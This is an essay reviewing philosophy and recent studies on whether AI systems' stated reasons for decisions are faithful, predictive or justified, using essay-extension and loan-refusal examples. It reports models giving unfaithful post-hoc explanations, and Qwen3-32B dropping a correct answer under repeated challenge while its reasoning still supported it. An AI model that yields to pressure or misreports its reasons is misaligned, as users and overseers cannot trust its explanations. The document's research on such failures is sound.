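The developers could not determine which value of λ to choose from any record of the model's outputs, because the choice depends on whether the stated rule is worth following. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". If the model reported this rule accurately, we could predict its refusals perfectly, but the rule would still be a bad one.

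The philosopher Richard Moran made a related point about our own minds in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks whether you think there will be a war, you normally answer by deliberating about the state of the world, not by looking for evidence about yourself. Moran borrows Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Back at the casino, the gambler can treat his resolution as a psychological fact and estimate from his past lapses how likely he is to keep it. But he still has to decide whether to gamble, and if he merely waits to see what he will do, he has given up his resolution.

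If Ana appeals, a clerk might give the appeals panel a statistical model that predicts a 95% chance of rejection. The panel can't decide the appeal from that number, because its members still have to consider whether lateness was a good enough ground. They may cite their past decisions, since it is fair to treat like cases alike, but they would then be using those decisions as a reason to reject the appeal. A member could object that the earlier decisions were wrong, which would not be an objection to the forecast.

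### What a reason commits its author to

Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that saying someone knows something does more than describe their state. It places that state in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and ask others to do the same. He thought that trying to analyse knowledge entirely in terms of facts about behaviour or psychology was a mistake like deriving "ought" from "is".

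Robert Brandom develops this into a theory of assertion, in which reasons bring commitments with them. As Muhammad explains it, other people keep score of a speaker's claims by working out what else she is committed to, and whether she is still entitled to it. Her commitments include consequences she hasn't noticed, and these depend on what else is true. Saying that a raspberry is red normally commits you to its being ripe, while saying the same of a blackberry commits you to its being unripe.

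Ana can likewise hold the essay system to its stated reason, that her request was late. If another student sent an equally late request with an equally weak excuse, that reason counts against him too. If the system granted his request, Ana can demand that somebody withdraw the reason, explain the difference between the two cases or change one of the decisions.

### Whether commitments are only patterns of behaviour

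A reductionist can say that a forecaster with enough data could predict people's reactions to the system as well as its answers. Students complain when the system breaks its own rule, the university overturns some of its decisions, and the developer retrains it. On this view, saying that the system has a commitment means that people expect certain answers from it and react badly to others.

No pattern of past behaviour determines which continuation is correct. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who counts in twos correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in 1982 with an invented operation, "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If you have never added a number of 57 or more, all your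 past answers fit both operations.

The essay system's decisions raise the same difficulty. If it has refused every late request up to the end of February, its record fits both the rule "refuse late requests" and the rule "refuse late requests until 1 March, then grant them". A forecaster might know what the system will do in March, but this won't tell her whether granting a late request on 2 March breaks the first rule or follows the second. Adding people's reactions to the record doesn't help, because people can complain without justification or stay silent because they didn't notice.

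The reductionist might therefore define the correct continuation as the one the community would accept if it were well informed. Kripke's interpretation of Wittgenstein gives community agreement an important role, and philosophers still dispute whether there is anything more to correctness. We don't have to resolve that dispute, because the normative reading fails on this definition too. According to that reading, facts about the system's outputs are enough, but this definition makes correctness depend on facts about people.

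### Whether a language model can commit itself

Brandom's theory was about people, and some philosophers deny that language models can make assertions at all. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) argues that models can't learn or understand causal relations. Tiehen holds that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, so models can't do that either. They therefore can't perform speech acts such as asserting or promising, because a speaker must intend the audience to recognise what she is trying to do. Models perform fairly well on tests of reasoning about other minds, but Tiehen attributes this to a different mechanism from the one people use. The argument depends heavily on the claim about causal relations, and anyone who thinks that models can learn about causes from text will reject it.

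Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, instead questions whether language requires such complicated intentions. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie doesn't have them, and the words of a judge who says "I hereby sentence you" get their force partly from the judge's role. Leighton concludes that language models take part in linguistic practice. They respond to norms, for example by adjusting an answer when someone corrects it, but they don't own those norms, because they don't treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable.

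Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, go further in applying Brandom's theory to language models. They point out that the theory starts from the norms of language rather than mental states, so we can apply it without deciding whether a model has a mind. They also propose that truth for a language model is a kind of consensus, which the model acquires partly through training on people's rankings of its answers. This makes the normative side of the theory rather thin, since a ranking records which answer someone preferred, and people can prefer a bad argument.

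Bell (2026) offers a more cautious option in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. Philosophers usually define testimony as requiring intentions, which Bell presumes current AI systems lack. Bell keeps this definition but recommends treating a system as if it were a human witness when that helps us answer a question about it, without claiming that it is one. We can likewise test the essay system as if it had committed itself to its reason. But this doesn't justify blaming the system, since blame requires someone who really made the commitment.

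### Who has to answer for the refusal

Whatever we conclude about the model, the university sent Ana the refusal and should answer for it. An official who signs a letter that a colleague drafted is responsible for what it says, even if he hasn't read it carefully, and the same should hold when a model drafted it. The university can also reopen her case, change the rule and apologise for the delay, which the model can't do. The developer also bears some responsibility if it promised that the model would follow the university's rules or report its reasons accurately. Muhammad warns that institutions that treat a model's explanations as justifications may shift responsibility away from the people who should bear it.

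European law gives an example of how to assign that responsibility. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. Dun & Bradstreet didn't give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and an Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what the company had to tell her.

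The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its judgment in Case C-203/22 in February 2025. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), whoever controls the data must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data the assessment used and how. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

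The duty falls on the company, not on its software. A convincing explanation that a language model wrote afterwards would satisfy the duty only if it described the principles actually applied in the decision. The Court did not require those principles to be good, but it wanted the customer to be able to understand and challenge the decision. A prediction that she would be refused again would not have helped her do that.

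### Challenging a stated reason

The university can check how well the system's reason stands up before Ana has to. A tester begins by drawing out a consequence of the reason. If lateness makes an extension unfair to other students, then Ben's late request should fail as well. The tester then finds a case that conflicts with this consequence. If the system has granted Ben's request, the tester can put both decisions to it and ask whether it stands by Ana's refusal. These are the main ways it could respond:

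| Response | Example | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer | Grants Ana an extension | Whether it now grants similar requests |
| Changes its reason | "Late requests need a good excuse" | Whether the new reason fits its other decisions |
| Contradicts itself | Insists that no late request can succeed and that Ben's should have | Whether it does so again when asked afresh |
| Concedes in words only | Apologises to Ana but keeps the refusal and the reason | Whether anything changes in later cases |

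Changing the reason isn't necessarily a fault, because people also discover exceptions to their rules when someone shows them a hard case. The tester should therefore try the amended reason on a new student, perhaps one who asked late because of a funeral. If the system has to amend its reason for each new case, its reasons aren't guiding its decisions.

In November 2025, Muhammad ran a small test of this kind on Claude Sonnet's reply about AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude had opposed a ban, partly because such companions could give lonely people "genuine comfort". He first asked it to reconsider the question in terms such as "manipulative targeting". Claude agreed that these were serious concerns but still preferred regulation, arguing that we regulate social media without banning it. He then asked it to assume that long-term studies had found that AI companions made people more withdrawn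 and harmed their mental health. Claude acknowledged that this conflicted with its earlier claim and said that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread, but it never said that the claim about comfort had been false.

Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing a revision than at making one. This seems a little harsh, since he had made up the evidence, and a careful person might also answer a hypothetical case with a hypothetical revision. A real conflict between two of a system's decisions, like those about Ana and Ben, is a better test because the system can't treat it as hypothetical.

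### Stated principles against choices

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' stated principles with their choices on a larger scale. They put 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then gave the models specific cases. The probability that a model favoured a principle differed between the general questions and the cases by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. If a model endorsed a principle in nine wordings out of ten but followed it in only about half of the cases, the difference would be about 0.4. The researchers had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, although it did make choices in specific cases.

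Some of these differences are not contradictions. GPT agreed that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. When swerving would kill two people, it stayed on course. The researchers count this as a deviation, but someone who accepts one death to save five hasn't said whether they would accept two. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. The answer is a prediction about people, so it doesn't commit the model to choosing that way itself.

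The specific cases about partners are more revealing. Choosing as Peter, GPT preferred a very attractive woman to a richer one of average appearance. When it chose as Kate between two men with the same looks and incomes as those women, it preferred the richer man and explained that she would value compatibility and stability. That reason applies equally to Peter. As in GPT-5.2's driving dilemma, the explanation doesn't mention the only fact that changed, which here is gender.

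Later studies suggest how to avoid false contradictions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model separately whether reporting someone is right, what people would do, and whether the model itself would report them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer that two actions are equally good or that the choice depends on the circumstances, so that a forced guess isn't mistaken for a principle.

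Gu and colleagues also found that a model tends to stay consistent with what it said earlier in a conversation, so they started a new conversation for every question. A tester who wants to know whether the system's stated reason governs its decisions about other students should do the same. But to challenge the reason, the tester has to use a conversation where the system can see what it wrote.

### Whether a system ranks the considerations it cites

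Many justifications claim that one consideration outweighs another, as when the essay system puts fairness to other students above Ana's need for time. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' choices are compatible with such a ranking. In their example, a system choosing between military targets judges that distressing civilians is worse than damaging an ally's tanks, that damaging the tanks is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than distressing civilians. It could defend each judgement well, but no ranking of the three harms fits them all.

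The researchers gave five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. They used six groups of violations, from more to less severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices. In 36 of these, a single ranking fitted the model's more likely choice in every pair. Only 8 sets met a stricter standard, in which the model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and 6 meeting the stricter standard.

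A model might reasonably rank the violations differently when they become more severe, but the order in which it reads them shouldn't matter. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. People also show order effects in moral choices. An earlier study, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* by Oh and Demberg (2025), found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements.

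When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. An auditor who looked only at the averages could therefore describe a moral outlook that the model never applied to anyone. An important limit of the study is that the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and they might have been more consistent if they had reasoned first.

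### Giving up a sound reason under pressure

A system should change its mind when someone gives it a good objection, but not merely because someone objects. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models factual questions and then challenged their answers eight times without offering new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C, that tonsil tissue lies between two folds at the back of the mouth. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model worked through the question again, concluded in its chain of thought that the answer was C, and then told the user it was D.

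On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B abandoned 12.0% of its correct answers when it could reason first and 30.1% when it couldn't. In about half of the cases where it reasoned and abandoned a correct answer, its chain of thought still supported that answer when it first switched. Without the separate reasoning, the figure was 12.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between the answer a model works out and the answer it gives. But because the model switched much less often when it reasoned, the gap appeared in only about 6 of every 100 questions with reasoning and 4 without. Reasoning mainly helped the model keep its correct answers. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) likewise found that eight of nine reasoning models withstood repeated challenges better than GPT-4o.

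Ana couldn't detect this failure from the refusal alone, so whoever runs the system needs to compare its answers with its reasoning.

The tester's choices can also make a system look weaker than it is. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a small Qwen model gave up 38.7% of its correct answers when a length limit cut off its reply to the challenge, but only 12.4% when it was able to finish, though the questions that needed longer replies may also have been harder. The study separately counts replies that open with an apology but keep the correct answer, because a tester who read only the opening would think the model had abandoned its answer.

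To test whether a system responds to the content of an objection, we can keep the objection the same and change what surrounds it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) does this with 13 kinds of pressure. The user pushes the same answer in the same words each time, but may first do something like appeal to an authority or express despair. For the essay system, a tester could point out the conflict with Ben's case both politely and angrily, then complain just as angrily about a conflict that doesn't exist. A system that holds to its reasons should take the real conflict seriously in either tone and reject the invented one.

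### Moral performance and moral competence

These tests all check whether a system responds to the right considerations. Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and colleagues proposed a way to study this in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well by imitating the moral reasoning in its training data, which they call the facsimile problem.

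The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, explained the proposed tests to the UAB Reporter (2026). Testers should use unfamiliar cases, so that a model can't simply recall what people have written about them. They should then change some details that matter morally and others that don't. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. May says that a system "producing predictions but not responding to the relevant reasons" isn't competent, and he doesn't think any current system is.

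Haas and colleagues also stress that moral standards vary between cultures. Wasson and colleagues report that Haas's group thinks a model with many users should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments. A tester therefore has to specify which standards apply before calling two answers inconsistent. This is fairly easy at a single university with published rules, but much harder for a chatbot that gives advice worldwide.

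Statistics can show that the essay system refuses more requests on Fridays, or that a student's stay in hospital makes it more lenient, but not which of these differences is a fault. The day of the week might matter if nobody can read a medical certificate until Monday, and someone at the university has to decide whether that is a good enough reason to make a student wait.

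## Deciding what the evidence allows one to claim

A stated reason might improve forecasts of a system's answers, yet have no effect on those answers and be a poor reason for them. Anyone who reports that "the system explained its decision" therefore has to say whether the evidence indicates that the reason helps predict the decision, affected it, or is a good reason for it.

### What a claim to explain requires

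Wang proposes that we credit a model with the strongest claim its evidence supports. The paper is about language models that account for human choices, such as whether someone will accept a gamble. If a model predicts new choices accurately, it has captured a pattern in what people choose. If readers find its rationales coherent and psychologically sensible, it is good at writing rationales. To explain the choices, its account must track whatever produced them. We may still credit a model that hasn't met this condition with suggesting an explanation worth testing.

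Suppose a model predicts that people will refuse a coin toss that wins them $110 or loses them $100, and its stated reason is loss aversion. By Wang's standard, a researcher who calls this an explanation must name its target. Loss aversion is a different target from a general dislike of risk, and a rationale that mentions both shouldn't get credit for whichever one later fits the data.

The evidence must also rule out weaker explanations of the same results. For example, one program might guess the choice and another might write a plausible reason for the guess, which it could do by repeating textbook psychology.

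The tests must suit the claim. To test for loss aversion, the researcher could give some people $100 and offer them a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100, and offer others a choice between a certain $100 and an even chance of $210 or nothing. The final sums are the same, but only the first offer mentions a loss. If people refuse the toss because they hate losses, more people should gamble in the second group, whereas if they only dislike risk, the two groups should gamble equally often. For a claim about what people attend to, eye movements might be better evidence. The researcher must also state the claim's scope, because success with these gambles wouldn't show that the model explains medical or moral decisions.

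Wang argues that this standard is fair to models even if people's accounts of their own choices are unreliable too, because psychologists don't take those accounts at face value either.

### When a system explains itself

A rationale could accurately describe how a language model predicted that someone would refuse a gamble and still be wrong about why that person refused. When a system explains its own answer, however, the explanation is about the process inside the system. This makes testing easier, because researchers can run the system again, change one fact, or alter its internal activity, which they can't do with a person who has already chosen.

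But it is harder to rule out that a system is only narrating a decision it made on other grounds, since it already has its answer when it writes a post-hoc explanation. By replacing a model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, Mayne and colleagues in effect tested how well such a narrator would do.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims. If "high debt" is the stated reason for refusing an applicant, it could mean that the refusal depended on the debt, or that the debt was enough for a refusal whatever else was true. When an applicant has two faults that are each enough for a refusal, the refusal doesn't depend on either one, because the other would still have led to it.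 Shanklin and colleagues think the choice between such claims should depend on what the explanation is for.

### What usefulness shows

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a system's explanations can be highly plausible but questionably faithful, and still be "actionable", meaning that they help people make better decisions and act on them. For example, a model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. The doctor can check that evidence, so whether it influenced the model matters little.

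Yet they also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". The two positions are compatible if we distinguish between using an explanation as an argument and using it as a report. The doctor uses the text as an argument about a patient, and can judge it on its merits. A refused loan applicant who pays off her debts because of an explanation relies on it as a report of how the lender decides. So the text's usefulness to the doctor doesn't justify claiming that it describes the system.

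Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest comparing people's decisions with and without explanations, though they ran no experiments. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, provide a method for this comparison. For a given task, they estimate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the available information, how much of that gain people already achieve unaided, and how much people improve when they see the explanation.

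Guo and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that an attribution method had identified as important raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. So an explanation can help people even if it contains no information about the system. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

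A true reason can also be useless. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals under fixed rules, including those for US public housing. One family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified them. The model's explanation covered only the assets. If the family had reduced their assets and applied again, the housing authority would still have refused them because of the home.

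To succeed, an applicant has to change at least one fact in every independent ground for refusal. In cases that Arunkumar V chose because they usually had several grounds, 37% of the explanations that fully stated one true ground cited nothing the person could change to get a different result. Other language models used as judges barely detected the problem when asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge rated a workable explanation above an unworkable one about 97% of the time.

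These models explained rules that people had written, so the study doesn't test whether they know their own reasons. But a system with perfect knowledge of its own reasons could let an applicant down in the same way, by mentioning only one reason.

### An invented loan case

The following case is invented, including all its figures. A lender uses a language model as a loan assistant. For each application, the assistant writes a reason and then a verdict. It refuses Rosa a car loan, writing, "Existing debt repayments are too high for the applicant's income." The lender has tested the assistant on 2,000 counterfactual questions and some further cases, with these results:

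| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting its answers without its reasons | 84% correct |
| Predicting its answers with its reasons | 88% correct |
| Predicting its answers with another model's explanations | 87.5% correct |
| Altering the stated reason before it answers | 3% of answers change |
| Showing it a case that conflicts with its reason | It repairs its answer or its reason 60% of the time |

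The assistant's reasons remove a quarter of the prediction errors (an NSG of 0.04/0.16 = 0.25), and the other model's explanations remove nearly as many (0.035/0.16 ≈ 0.22). The difference is ten correct guesses in 2,000. Chance could easily produce that difference if, for example, the assistant's explanation alone led to a correct guess on 55 questions and the other model's alone did on 45.

By Wang's standard, the lender can say that the reasons help people predict the assistant's answers to questions like these. It can't yet say that the assistant explains its decisions, because a narrator did almost as well.

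The 3% figure should be compared with how often the assistant's answers change when the lender reruns it without altering anything. If that happens 2% of the time, the alterations may account for only about one percentage point. The figure also concerns only the written sentence. The assistant can read Rosa's debts directly from her application, so it might refuse her because of them whatever sentence it writes.

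An auditor may conclude that the reasons contain some information about how the assistant decides, and that an outsider could supply nearly all of it. If the conflicts were genuine, the auditor may also report that the assistant kept both the decision and the conflicting reason in 40% of those cases. None of the results shows whether the assistant treats men and women alike. To find out, the auditor should ask for matched applications covering every combination of the applicant's debt and sex.

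An engineer may conclude that rewriting the assistant's reasons would probably leave most of its decisions unchanged, but she doesn't yet know what she would have to change instead. She should next lower the debt in an application while keeping the original written reason. If the verdict changes, the assistant is using the debt figure independently of the written reason, and she can look inside the model for where it does so. If the verdict stays the same, she should try changing other facts. She should also split the 60% into corrected decisions and reworded reasons, because an assistant that only rewords its reasons still makes the same decisions.

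Rosa can conclude very little about her own refusal from these averages. She can treat the sentence as the lender's stated reason and challenge it, for instance by showing that the debt figure is wrong or that the lender approved someone with the same debts and income. But she can't infer that paying off her debts would get her the loan.

Rosa should ask the lender to rerun her application several times with lower debts and everything else unchanged. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim about a model directly verifiable when running the model on a particular case shows whether the claim is true. "With half the debt, this application would succeed" can be checked this way, but "Debt was the main reason" can't be until somebody decides what "main" means. If the assistant refuses the edited applications too, she should ask which combination of changes would succeed.

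If Rosa lived in the United States, the law would give her part of what she needs. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the federal consumer finance regulator's official interpretation of the rules on credit refusals, requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must include every principal reason. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. According to Shanklin and colleagues, lenders still had to give reasons after the regulator withdrew related guidance in 2025 and the rules changed in 2026.

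Even an accurate notice of the reasons for a credit decision may direct an applicant to the wrong problem. Shanklin and colleagues describe a score in which a higher number means a greater risk of default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. One established method divides the 4 points equally between the two factors that produce them, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would remove all 4 points. An applicant who needed to lower her score by 3.5 could do so by correcting just one of them, whereas if she followed the notice she would have to correct both named factors.

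### Common errors of inference

Most mistakes about stated reasons come from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

- From plausible to faithful. The sentence about Rosa's debts would sound just as sensible if her postcode had decided the matter.
- From predictive to causal. The other model's explanations improved predictions almost as much as the assistant's own, and they can't have caused its answers, because the assistant never saw them.
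- From average to single case. Altering the reason changed 3% of answers overall, but this could mean 30% of answers to borderline applications and none of the rest. If Rosa's application was borderline, the written reason might have mattered a good deal.
- From true to complete. Even if Rosa's debts did affect the verdict, her sex or postcode may have affected it too.
- From faithful to justified. The assistant could report exactly why it expected Rosa to default, and the forecast could still be poor. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tested three small language models on loan repayment. Their scores mean that, given one borrower who repaid and one who didn't, they would have ranked the two correctly only about 59% to 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
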